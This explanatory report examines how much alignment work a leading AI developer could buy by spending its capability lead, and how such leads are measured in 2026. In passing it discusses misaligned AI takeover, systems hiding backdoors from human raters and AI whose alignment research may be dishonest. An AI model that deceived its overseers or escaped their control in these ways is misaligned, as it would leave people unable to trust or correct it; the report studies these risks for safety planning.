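# How much alignment work a capability lead of months or years can buy

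## What does it mean to spend a capability lead on alignment?

A capability lead is the distance between the most advanced AI developer, called the leader, and the next one, called the follower. Each can be a company or a country. Writers usually measure the lead in time. A leader has a six-month lead if the follower needs six months to build systems as capable as the leader's current ones. Spending a lead, which some writers call burning it, means slowing capability work, letting the follower come closer, and using the time to make the leader's own systems safe.

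Interest in the idea comes from a worry about superintelligence, AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. Some researchers fear a misaligned takeover, in which AI systems with unintended goals gain control that humans cannot take back, and want more time to prevent it. A leader can spend its own lead without the consent of the many governments and companies that would have to agree to a worldwide slowdown. It is much harder to say how much this would improve safety.

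### Alignment work and its timing

Alignment work is research and engineering meant to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers intend, and to check that they do. One standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. The system produces answers, people rate them, and training strengthens whatever behavior earned good ratings. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), chapter *IIIc. Superalignment*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner explains why he expects this method to break down. If a system writes a million lines of code in a programming language it invented, a human rater can't tell whether the code contains a security backdoor. The rating then carries no information, and training can't penalize bad behavior that nobody can see.

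Researchers therefore look for methods that still work when the system knows more than its supervisors. An AI assistant might point a human checker to the one suspicious line among a million. Researchers also search a model's internal states for signs that it is lying, or plant a flaw in a model to see whether safety training removes it. Much of this work can start on weaker models. Aschenbrenner and colleagues at OpenAI had a small model supervise a larger one, as a stand-in for humans supervising a superhuman system. The larger model outperformed its supervisor but fell short of its full ability.

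Researchers can test whether a method that works on a weak model also works on a strong one only when the strong one exists, or nearly exists. In the fable that opens Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), most of a flock of sparrows flies off to find an owl's egg, and the few that stay behind to study owl-taming find it very hard without an owl to practice on. Aschenbrenner thinks that the passage from roughly human-level systems to vastly superhuman ones could take less than a year. Over those months the familiar methods would stop working, and a failure that once meant a rude chatbot could mean a catastrophe. Designs would also change, since early systems may reason in English that people can read, and he expects later ones to switch to something more efficient. Work done years in advance may therefore concern the wrong kind of system, and work done afterward may come too late. This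 is the case for a delay at the end, when researchers have a system with most of the relevant properties but have not yet built a dangerous one.

Earlier time has value too. Bostrom thought that the risk of superintelligence would fall over several decades of waiting, partly because the field was so young that most of the best ideas he knew of were less than ten years old. If the problem proved very hard, useful progress might continue for a century or more. A lead of months provides only a short period late in the process, and its value depends on that period being unusually productive.

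The value of a lead also depends on how long the takeoff lasts, meaning the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to superintelligence. Bostrom, who starts the clock at roughly human-level intelligence, calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days. In a slow takeoff, people can try one approach after another and train new experts, so a few extra months change little. In a fast one, the outcome depends on preparations already made, and the leader has no chance to stop halfway. A lead of months or a few years matters most in a moderate takeoff. Several later writers expect something close to a moderate takeoff because of the research speed-up, which is how many times faster AI research proceeds with AI help than without it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, for example, predicts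 that AI able to replace human researchers would compress decades of intellectual and technological progress into years or months. Such a speed-up shortens the time before danger, but it can also multiply the alignment work that fits into a month if developers apply it to alignment.

### Why a close rival discourages delay

Building a system safely can take more time, money or computing power than building it as fast as possible. This difference is the safety tax. A developer that accepts it finishes later and, if it has a competitor, may lose the race. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) describes the resulting race to the bottom among states, in which each rushes to deploy a risky technology because it knows that if it holds back, a competitor may get the benefits of going first. In *Information Hazards in AI Races*, each competitor divides its resources between performance,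 which raises its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the chance of disaster. A competitor that overestimates its rival may put too much into performance.

How much a safety tax matters depends on the size of the lead. A tax of three months is a nuisance for a leader five years ahead, but it would drop a leader one month ahead to second place.

A race seems to lower precautions without driving them to zero. A competitor who cuts a precaution keeps the whole gain in speed and spreads the added danger over everyone else, but competitors still have reasons to be careful. In comments on Bostrom's book, reproduced in the reading-group post *Superintelligence 28*, Miles Brundage doubted that safety and capability have to conflict. Customers may reward careful companies, and AI that works closely with people over long periods may need to be safe to be useful at all. The post adds that even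 a selfish competitor has reason to take some precautions, because winning control of a ruined world is worth nothing.

### A leader six months ahead

In a simple case, a company has a system on January 1 that can do a good deal of AI research by itself, and its follower will have an equally capable system on July 1. The leader stops all capability work, while the follower continues at its old pace and steals nothing. The leader now has six months, a staff, a large stock of computing power and a very capable system whose goals it is unsure of.

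The leader has to decide what to aim for. Aligning a superintelligence outright in six months would be extremely ambitious, and Aschenbrenner does not believe human researchers could do it directly. His more modest target is to make somewhat superhuman systems trustworthy enough to do the remaining alignment research. This leads to a handoff, when humans let AI systems take over the development and alignment of their successors. A leader with this target spends the six months finding out whether its system deserves that trust, and fixing the system if it does not.

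The leader also has to decide how much to use the system in that work. Automated alignment research, in which AI systems do most of the research while humans set goals and check results, could produce far more in six months than the staff could alone. But relying on a system's findings about alignment is awkward while its honesty is in doubt, and if the staff checks everything by hand, they lose much of the time the system saved.

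The leader also has to decide when to resume capability work. If it resumes on May 1, it has spent four months of its lead and kept two. If it waits until July 1, it has spent the whole lead, and two developers enter the most dangerous period at the same time, each with a strong reason to hurry. The follower may not have done any alignment work in the meantime, and what the leader has learned makes the follower's system safer only if the leader shares it and the follower applies it.

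The simplest way for a leader to spend its lead is to pause capability research entirely. It can also continue at half speed, or move computing power from capability research to alignment research, keeping its schedule for the next system but accepting a weaker one. All of these plans would fail if a follower stole the leader's trained system, because the follower would catch up that same day.

### Four quantities

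A phrase like "six months of lead" often refers to four separate quantities in discussions of such cases, and an argument that establishes one can seem to establish all four.

A capability lead is how far one developer is ahead of another, and the leader decides how much of that time to spend on alignment, from none to all. A leader that needs investors or fears a hostile state may refuse to give up even a week of a long lead. The amount of alignment research it can do in the time it spends depends on its staff, its computing power and how much AI speeds up the research. If AI makes the research three times as fast, four months produce as much as twelve would have without the speed-up.

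The value of a lead ultimately depends on how much risk the work removes, which can't be inferred from the other three. Suppose, for illustration, that this year's worth of research lowers the chance of a misaligned takeover from 20 percent to 15. The lead has then reduced the risk by five percentage points. If the research dealt with the wrong problem, the lead has not reduced the risk at all, however long it was. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes roughly this view. It argues that AI researchers lack any real understanding of the insides of their systems and have almost no chance of success, so it makes no difference who wins the race or how careful the winner is. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, calls the technical problem solvable and sees easy gains all over the field. Someone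 who agrees with him will value four months highly, while someone who agrees with the website will value them at close to zero, even if both accept the same figures for the lead and the speed-up.

The last quantity should also be net of any other kinds of risk that spending the lead adds, such as the risk that a less careful follower reaches superintelligence first.

### Bostrom and Aschenbrenner on using a lead

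Bostrom's book contains the parts of this idea but doesn't quite propose it. For six strategic technologies of the twentieth century, he estimated how long the second superpower took to match the first. The gaps ranged from about one month, for human spaceflight, to about sixty, for missiles with several independently targeted warheads, and he concluded that gaps of a few months to a few years are typical. His best-known example of a six-month lead is about power. A project takes nine months to get from human-level AI to the crossover point, after which most of the system's improvement comes from its own work, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. A leader six months ahead gets there in month 12. The follower reaches its own crossover point in month 15, so the leader has three months to shut its rival down for good.

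In the same example, a leader that spent four months on alignment would finish in month 16, after the follower had passed its crossover point, and might lose the opportunity for dominance. Bostrom does not draw this conclusion, but the months spent on alignment would come out of the same lead that creates the opportunity.

He does describe a lead spent on safety in a passage about whole brain emulations, which are software copies of human brains. If the first emulations were cooperative and safety-minded, ran 100,000 times faster than a biological brain, and had six undisturbed months, they could think about the control problem (his term for how to control what a superintelligence does) for fifty thousand years. That figure measures only the amount of work. The scenario also relies on researchers with human motives, whom their employers have reason to trust. A developer using AI systems of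 uncertain alignment lacks that assurance. In discussing a model of AI races, he also says that a leader who knows it is ahead has some margin for extra precautions. He proposes collaboration among the competitors as a remedy for haste, because it would remove much of the reason to race.

Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* (chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*) that a healthy lead would let the United States and its allies "cash in" parts of it to get safety right, perhaps by delaying six months in the middle of the takeoff or by moving a large share of computing power to alignment. He thought that two years would be a healthy lead and that two months would leave no margin, because American developers, fearing China, would then rush through the takeoff at full speed. He had little hope for the alternative that Bostrom favored, because if falling a few months behind could mean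 falling behind forever, each party to a treaty would have too strong a reason to break it.

Aschenbrenner's argument is mostly about the first two quantities, the length of the lead and the freedom to spend it. The six months and the two years are his judgments, and he does not estimate how much risk a delay of either length would remove. He also wants to use the two years for more than alignment: to secure a decisive military advantage and to bring China to the negotiating table once it sees that it cannot win. Spending six months on alignment would leave eighteen for the other two goals, which may be enough, though he also considers it plausible that a lead of mere months could be decisive. The lead he describes is also a national one. An American company two months ahead of a domestic competitor cannot use a two-year national lead unless its domestic rivals slow down as well.

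Other writers, such as Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, think in longer spans. With four others, they wrote a new essay calling for a slower race, and in July 2026 they told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that delay gives society more time to solve the problems superintelligence poses. Their plan would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade or so; they otherwise expect it to take a single year. If safety work takes a decade, a six-month lead covers at most a twentieth of it, unless AI systems can do the work many times faster than people.

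The value of a lead therefore depends on several questions, some factual and some closer to guesswork. How long is the lead, and can the leader know that while it still has time to act? How many months can the leader delay before the follower catches up? How much alignment research can be done in those months once AI systems do most of it, and can anyone trust the results? How much of the risk would that research remove, and how much would remain that only years of work could address? Would a leader that had those months actually use them for safety, with a rival behind it and money to be made?

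## How is a lead measured, and how long are the leads of 2026?

A capability lead is the time the follower will take to catch up, so nobody can observe it in advance. Researchers can observe the lag, which is the time since the leader was where the follower is now. If a Chinese model released in July scores as well as the best American model did in February, the lag is five months, and people usually call it a five-month lead. That is right only if the follower covers the remaining distance as fast as the leader did.

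### From points to months

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, and scores all other models relative to these two. A combined index can compare models tested on different benchmarks. It also stays useful for longer than a single benchmark, which can't separate the best models once they all answer nearly every question correctly.

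Converting a lead from points to months requires knowing how fast the best scores rise. Epoch fitted a straight line to the scores of models that were the best available at release. The line has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. In early September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 2 points higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. At that rate, 2 points equal 52 days, so Anthropic was a little under two months behind, although it had released its model two days before OpenAI did.

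For models without reasoning, the line rises by only 6 points a year, so the same 2 points would equal four months. A lead in months therefore shrinks when progress speeds up, even if the difference in capability stays the same. The size of the speed-up is uncertain. Epoch AI found that growth accelerated by 90 percent on its own index in 2024, but by 40 percent on a measure of the length of tasks AI systems can complete.

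A figure like 52 days is also much less precise than it looks. Claude Fable 5, the best model in Epoch's data of September 1, scored 162.5, with a 90 percent interval from 159.3 to 165.8. If the newest models have similar intervals, a 2-point difference could easily be noise. Artificial Analysis (2026), which has its own combined index, gave Astra and Fable 5.1 the same score, though Astra used only about a third as much output text per task.

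Epoch also recomputes old scores as new test results come in, which can change who was ahead. In an edition with data to June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro led Claude Fable 5 by 0.3 points, but in the September edition Fable 5 led by 0.8.

Even with fixed scores, the lag depends on how it is measured. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, scored 149.2 when it came out in April 2026. Epoch's trend line had passed that level in mid-July 2025, a lag of nine months. But the frontier moves in jumps, and until October 2025 the best American model scored no more than one point above V4 Pro. If scores within a point count as equal, the lag is six and a half months. It would have been five months if the OpenAI model that ended the tie in October had scored a tenth of a point less. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested V4 Pro on its own set of benchmarks and put it about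 eight months behind.

### Time horizons, computing power, release dates and research speed

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's 50 percent time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Horizons grow by doubling, so Epoch AI takes their logarithm before comparing them with other measures. Suppose the leader's horizon is eight hours and the follower's is two. The leader is two doublings ahead, and if horizons double every four months, its lead is eight months.

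Unlike an index score, a horizon has a meaning outside the test, and it may be a better guide to whether a system can do research alone. But METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, so the results are weak evidence about other fields. The tasks also have to be long enough. If the longest takes a person a day and two models can both finish it, the test can't show which is ahead.

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, tracks capability only loosely. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4 and that OpenAI used roughly an eighth of that for GPT-5, though it labels these estimates speculative. GPT-5 came out a month later and scored 3 points higher. DeepSeek used about 10²⁵ operations for V4 Pro, less than half of what Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI released three years earlier. Going by training compute, DeepSeek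 would be more than three years behind, but V4 Pro scores 23 points higher than GPT-4.

A developer's stock of chips shows how large a model it could train next and how many experiments it could run at once, but not how well it uses the chips. Google controlled the most AI computing power of any company in April 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, yet it had the top-scoring model for only 23 days in the twelve months to September 2026.

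Release dates are the easiest evidence to collect and the least informative. A company may hold back a finished model for months to test it, make it cheaper to run, or wait for a rival's announcement. Epoch lists OpenAI's o3 as published on December 20, 2024, and released on April 16, 2025. OpenAI's older model o1 held first place in the public ranking for most of those four months and then lost it to Google, while OpenAI already had a better model. Every measure that relies on public models has this weakness, including the ECI.

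A developer's internal research speed-up may matter more than any of these for how the lead will develop. Suppose the leader is two months ahead and its own AI systems let it do research twice as fast as the follower. Over the next six months it makes a year of progress at the follower's pace, and its lead grows to eight months. An index at the start would show only the two-month lead. Figures for such speed-ups come mostly from the developers themselves, and outsiders have no common scale for comparing laboratories.

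### Leads between companies

OpenAI's GPT-4 stayed at the top of the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI counted 17 leading models after GPT-4 up to June 2026. Their median stay at the top was about seven weeks, and the longest was o1's, at 98 days.

The seven-week figure understates how long a company stays ahead, because Epoch restarts the count even when a company's new model overtakes its own previous one. From December 2025 to June 2026, four OpenAI models in a row held first place, for six months in all. Epoch also counts a change of leader whenever a model beats the top score, however slightly. Epoch says several models would have held first place for moderately longer if it required statistically significant differences.

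The time until another company had a better model is a more useful figure for a company that is considering using up its lead. Epoch's scores of September 1, 2026 give this time for every leading model from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro.

| Leading model | Release | First better-scoring model from another company | Days until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 7, 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 103 |
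| GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) | October 7, 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | November 18, 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | December 11, 2025 | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 126 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | February 5, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 112 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | March 5, 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 96 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | April 23, 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 47 |

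The median is 96 days. This measure comes close to the definition of a lead, since it counts the time a follower needed, but it can change a lot depending on whether a near miss counts as catching up. Claude Opus 4.6 came within a tenth of a point of GPT-5.2 Pro after 56 days, and counting that as a tie would cut the longest figure in the table by more than half.

Other American companies were further back. In mid-August 2026, Google's best-scoring model was 5.4 points behind Claude Fable 5, xAI's was 6.3 points behind and Meta's was 7.3. At 14 points a year, these gaps equal between four and a half and a little over six months. Google's gap may overstate how far behind it was, because its best-scoring model belongs to Flash, its line of smaller and cheaper models. With that caveat, three of the richest AI developers in the United States trailed by about as much as the best Chinese one. Kimi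 K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, was 5.2 points behind Fable 5, slightly ahead of xAI and Meta.

### The United States and China

Every model at the frontier of the index since 2023 has come from the United States. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model and measures how long ago the best American model last scored the same or lower, counting scores less than a point apart as equal. By this measure, the American lead averaged seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025 and ranged from four months to fourteen. It peaked in May 2024, when a Chinese model first overtook GPT-4.

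The same method, applied to the scores that Epoch AI used in September, gives an average Chinese lag of about six months for January to August 2026. The daily figure ranged from 4.4 to 7.7 months. It rises by a day every day until a Chinese company releases a better model, then drops at once. It was about seven months on July 15 and fell to less than four and a half on July 16, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. By September 1 it was near six again. Quoted figures for the lag can therefore differ by two or three months depending on the day chosen.

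Uncertainty in a single score also makes the estimated lead less certain. Kimi K3's score of 157.3 has a 90 percent interval from 154.7 to 159.7. On Epoch's trend line, the lower end corresponds to early December 2025 and the upper end to mid-April 2026, so Kimi K3 could have been three to seven months behind the trend at its release.

CAISI's estimate of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro is above the average for 2026, but V4 Pro wasn't the best Chinese model on the ECI even when it came out. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier, scored almost 2 points higher. Eight months is a fair estimate for DeepSeek but probably a month or two too high for China as a whole.

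Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2026, by contrast, described the gap between American and Chinese models as "effectively closed", according to Business Today (2026). By its count, companies from the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025, and in March 2026 Anthropic's best model was ahead by only 2.7 percent.

The finding is based on scores from Arena, as Rogelberg (2026) explained in *Fortune*. On Arena, people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the answer they prefer. The site turns the votes into ratings that work much like chess ratings, where only the difference between two ratings is meaningful. If the leader's rating is around 1,500, a 2.7 percent lead is about 40 points, and the leader should win about 56 of every 100 votes.

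That is a small advantage, but it measures how much people like the answers to their own questions. Many of those questions are easy enough for both models to answer well, so people vote based on tone or layout. A percentage difference in ratings also can't be converted into time unless one knows how fast ratings rise. The Stanford result is good evidence that Chinese chatbots please their users about as much as American ones, but weak evidence about the hard technical work that a race to superintelligence would depend on.

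### Closed and open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. Most American frontier models are closed, while nearly all leading Chinese ones are open. The lag of open models therefore overlaps with the Chinese lag, but it measures how long after a capability first appears anyone with enough computers can have it.

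Epoch AI put this lag at four months on average between January 1 and May 28, 2026, using a generous test. It randomly resampled its benchmark results many times, recomputed all the scores each time, and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5 percent of the resamples. Under the stricter rule that the open model's score must be higher, the lag is six months. Epoch also reports an average gap of 8 points, which equals nearly seven months at 14 points a year.

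*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reported that two recent open models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, which suggests that open models are catching up. Epoch's general figure is weak evidence of the opposite, since its average for January 2023 to October 2025 was three months. Neither change is large compared with the differences between methods.

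### Why the measures disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from the developers' behavior. If a company trains a model on material that resembles the public benchmarks, the model's scores will rise faster than its usefulness. Companies everywhere have a motive to do this, but Epoch notes evidence that open models do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, whose questions nobody can train on. It thinks open developers may be working harder to raise their public scores. If so, its estimate of four months is too low. The estimate may also be too low because the leading closed laboratories don't always release their best models.

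Companies also choose which results to show. On the ECI, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scores slightly below Claude Opus 4.8 and 3.7 points below OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a gap of about three months. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reviewed the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself had published and found that Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. A reader of Moonshot's comparison could have concluded that China had caught up with OpenAI.

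Another reason is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation can give a follower much of the leader's performance at a fraction of the cost, and it probably works best on the kinds of task that appear most often in the stronger model's outputs. The copy can then score nearly as well as the original on common tests but fall well short on unusual ones.

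Kimi K3 may be a case of this. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker than the newest frontier models at hacking. One of the tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages and tracks how far a model gets toward a working attack. The leading American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to The Decoder, while Kimi K3 could not manage the hardest levels. The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible explanation. That is plausible, but the result alone can't confirm it, because Moonshot may have put less work into hacking than into other skills.

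Models can also be unusually strong in one field. GLM-5.2 was about seven months behind the American frontier on the ECI when it came out, at the upper end of the four to seven months that UK AISI found on hacking tasks. Kimi K3 has the opposite profile. Neither index scores nor hacking tests measure how well a system does AI research, which would decide how fast a follower closes the gap in a takeoff. A follower that is four months behind on general benchmarks could be much further behind at AI research, or hardly behind at all.

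### Who is ahead by weeks, months or years

OpenAI and Anthropic are weeks to about four months apart, and first place has passed from one to the other within the past year. Judging by the models released up to August 2026, both are about four to six months ahead of Google, xAI and Meta. The United States is most likely four to eight months ahead of China, and closed models are also months ahead of open-weight ones. These leads may be somewhat larger on hard and unfamiliar tasks, given what Epoch reports about private benchmarks. No developer or country has a lead of years in capability. A gap of that size appears only in training compute, and DeepSeek's results show that such a gap doesn't keep a follower years behind in performance.

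Two companies therefore hold the American lead over China, and they are much closer to each other than to any Chinese company. If one of them stopped for three months, it would probably lose first place to the other. If both stopped for six months, a Chinese company could catch up. The national lead in 2026 is between the two months that Aschenbrenner considered too short and the two years he considered healthy, but much closer to two months.

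## How sure can a leader be of its own lead?

A leader deciding whether to stop needs to know what models its rival has today, released or not. It knows its own unreleased models but usually sees only the rival's released ones, and comparing the two makes its lead look longer than it is. If its newest internal model is five months ahead of the rival's best public model, but the rival has an internal model two months ahead of that one, the real lead is three months. Comparing the two companies' public models avoids this error only if both hold their models back for the same length of time.

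### Models that outsiders can't see

OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it to the public, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). More recent delays seem shorter. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

Outsiders do hear rumors. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post on the blog of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, Buck and Anders guess that a job at a leading developer would be about as useful to a well-connected outsider as seeing 2.5 months into the future. Their guess covers everything useful for safety, not just capabilities, so it only roughly indicates how outdated an outsider's picture of capabilities is. They think that competition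 currently forces companies to release models quickly, and that a company confident of its lead could keep them secret for longer.

From mid-August to late October 2026, METR studied how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Three of the models were still unreleased when METR published its report on November 5. Anthropic had finished training the first of these in July and the last in September or October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7, and METR attributed the difference to its inclusion of newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

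At 1.7 times the old pace, a year brings about 20 months of progress, and at 1.9 times it brings about 23. A rival relying on the public figure of 1.7 would therefore have missed two or three months of progress. That figure is well inside METR's interval, so the difference could be noise. The blogger Zvi makes a stronger point in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The unreleased models' scores don't fit the view that Anthropic made one jump, with Mythos, and then returned to its old pace, but someone who saw only the public models could still argue for it.

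People who follow the field closely had expected less. Zvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had forecast a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. Anthropic can't measure its speed precisely. Staff who used its best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. METR gave these answers little weight, because people had answered with little effort and a gain for one person doesn't carry over to the whole company. METR's own estimate was a speed-up of 2 times, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. In an earlier review of Anthropic's evidence on automated research, METR (2026) had found that the company counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. If a developer with all its own data is this unsure of its pace, its estimate of a rival's pace must be worse.

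A rival can also be weaker than it looks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites internal data from OpenAI and Google showing that AI systems handle much shorter tasks in the companies' own work than benchmark trends suggest. METR similarly acknowledges that the index it used covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement. A leader that goes by a rival's scores may therefore fear a research speed-up that the rival doesn't have.

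### Unknown research and secret state programs

Developers can also be wrong about what their rivals know. According to Buck and Anders, people at Anthropic and OpenAI knew the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how large a model should be for a given amount of training data, before Google DeepMind published them. OpenAI was secretive about the training method behind its reasoning models, and Buck and Anders have heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed the other companies knew about the method. If so, its lead in that area was longer than it believed. DeepSeek's V3 model, on the other hand, was much better than most people expected, including employees of American AI companies.

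A secret state program would be harder to assess than a company, because it has no customers and never needs to release anything. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected companies or governments to keep systems with advanced coding or research skills increasingly to themselves. The most common reason, given in twelve interviews, was that a release would help competitors. In ten interviews, researchers said that companies need revenue and investors, so they would release their models. That pressure would hardly apply to a state program. Some also expected leaks and boasting to reveal what companies had built. Field, Douglas and Krueger had invited 182 people, so those who agreed to talk may not be typical.

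### Two errors about the atomic bomb

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might be working toward a uranium bomb, and fear of a German lead drew many physicists into the American project. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction. It was November 1944 before American investigators in Strasbourg found German papers showing that Germany's project was still at an early stage. In April 1945 they reached Haigerloch, where the physicist Werner Heisenberg's group had built a reactor that had never sustained a chain reaction, which put Germany at least 28 months behind on that step.

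The CIA historian Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, writes in passing that Heisenberg was close to a bomb when the Americans captured him. The failed reactor makes this hard to believe. The Allies had spent years fearing they were losing a race in which they were far ahead. They did not slow down after learning the truth in Strasbourg, and the United States tested its first bomb eight months later, in July 1945.

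American intelligence then made the opposite mistake about the Soviet Union. Steury traces the estimates of the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates, which in October 1946 expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. In December 1947 it thought a bomb before 1953 doubtful and one before 1951 almost impossible. From July 1948 it gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. It repeated those dates on August 24, 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested a bomb.

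The office had expected a lead of eight years, counting from the first American test, but the actual lead was a little over four. Five days before the Soviet test, the office's analysts believed that the United States had at least ten months left and most likely nearly four years.

The analysts had started from the supply of uranium. Prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had little good ore, the United States and Britain had bought up foreign supplies, and Western countries restricted exports of equipment. But the Soviets were already mining usable deposits in the Urals. Evidence of this reached Washington from a chemical plant at Bitterfeld in East Germany, which in early 1947 was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States produced three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure had no use outside nuclear work, and the shipments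 were enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts saw that this implied a large program, compared it with their figure for Soviet ore, and concluded that the program could not be going well.

Other information was mixed. The July 1948 *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, published by Atomic Archive, mentions that the Soviet leadership had been seriously worried about slow progress in the summer of 1947. By July 1949 the analysts had signs that the Soviets had finished what looked like a plant for extracting plutonium, according to a document released by the National Security Archive, but they kept mid-1950 as the earliest date for a Soviet bomb.

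The United States did much better at detecting the 1949 Soviet test than at predicting it. An interim detection network was operating routinely by that spring, and the White House announced the test on September 23, less than four weeks after it happened. The United States was surprised again in August 1953, when the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear weapon only nine months after the first American one, as the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* recounts.

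### Where the comparison with AI holds

The case of DeepSeek suggests that a government that judges a rival by its supply of advanced chips, and restricts exports of them, can make the same mistake as the analysts who counted uranium. In its work at Anthropic, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up there. It attributed roughly 80 percent of the speed-up to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. A rival that watched only Anthropic's computing power would have missed the change.

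Steury also faults the analysts for basing their timetable on the American project. The Soviets had help from spies, captured German scientists and research the Americans had published, and they knew from the start that a bomb would work. A follower in AI has similar advantages, since it can study the leader's products and doesn't have to explore the approaches that failed.

The comparison with the Soviet nuclear program is weaker on evidence about the rival. Soviet scientists published almost nothing useful about their nuclear work, while AI companies release models every few months and their employees talk to one another. An AI leader therefore knows much more about what its rival has recently done than the United States knew about the Soviets. But a nuclear test releases radioactive debris that can be detected from abroad, and finishing training on a dangerous model leaves no such trace.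 Theft also helped the Soviets less than it would help an AI follower, since they still had to build reactors after stealing American designs.

The 1949 error was roughly a factor of two. A developer that thinks it is six months ahead, but could be wrong by the same factor in either direction, has to allow for a lead of anywhere from three to twelve months.

### Stopping when the lead is uncertain

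Suppose the leader thinks its lead is equally likely to be three, six or twelve months, and the follower works at a steady pace throughout. If the leader stops for just under six months, the follower has a one-in-three chance of overtaking it, because the lead may be only three months. Stopping for seven months, the average of the three possible leads, raises the chance of being overtaken to two in three.

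The best length for a stop depends on what the stop achieves and how bad it is to be overtaken. For illustration, suppose a three-month stop lowers the chance of a misaligned takeover by 5 percentage points, a six-month stop by 8 and a twelve-month stop by 10. Longer stops add less because the most useful work comes first. Suppose also that the risk rises if the follower takes the lead, because the follower is less careful. The last three columns show the average net reduction in risk for three sizes of that increase.

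| Length of stop | Chance of being overtaken | Reduction from the work | Net, if being overtaken adds 4 points | Net, if it adds 8 | Net, if it adds 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just under 3 months | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Just under 6 months | 1 in 3 | 8 | 6.7 | 5.3 | 4 |
| Just under 12 months | 2 in 3 | 10 | 7.3 | 4.7 | 2 |

A leader that isn't very worried about its follower should stop for almost a year. One that expects 8 extra points of risk should stop for almost six months, and one that expects 12 should stop for less than three months. In the worst case, even the shortest stop in the table uses up nearly the whole lead. To be sure of keeping a month in reserve, the leader has to resume after two months.

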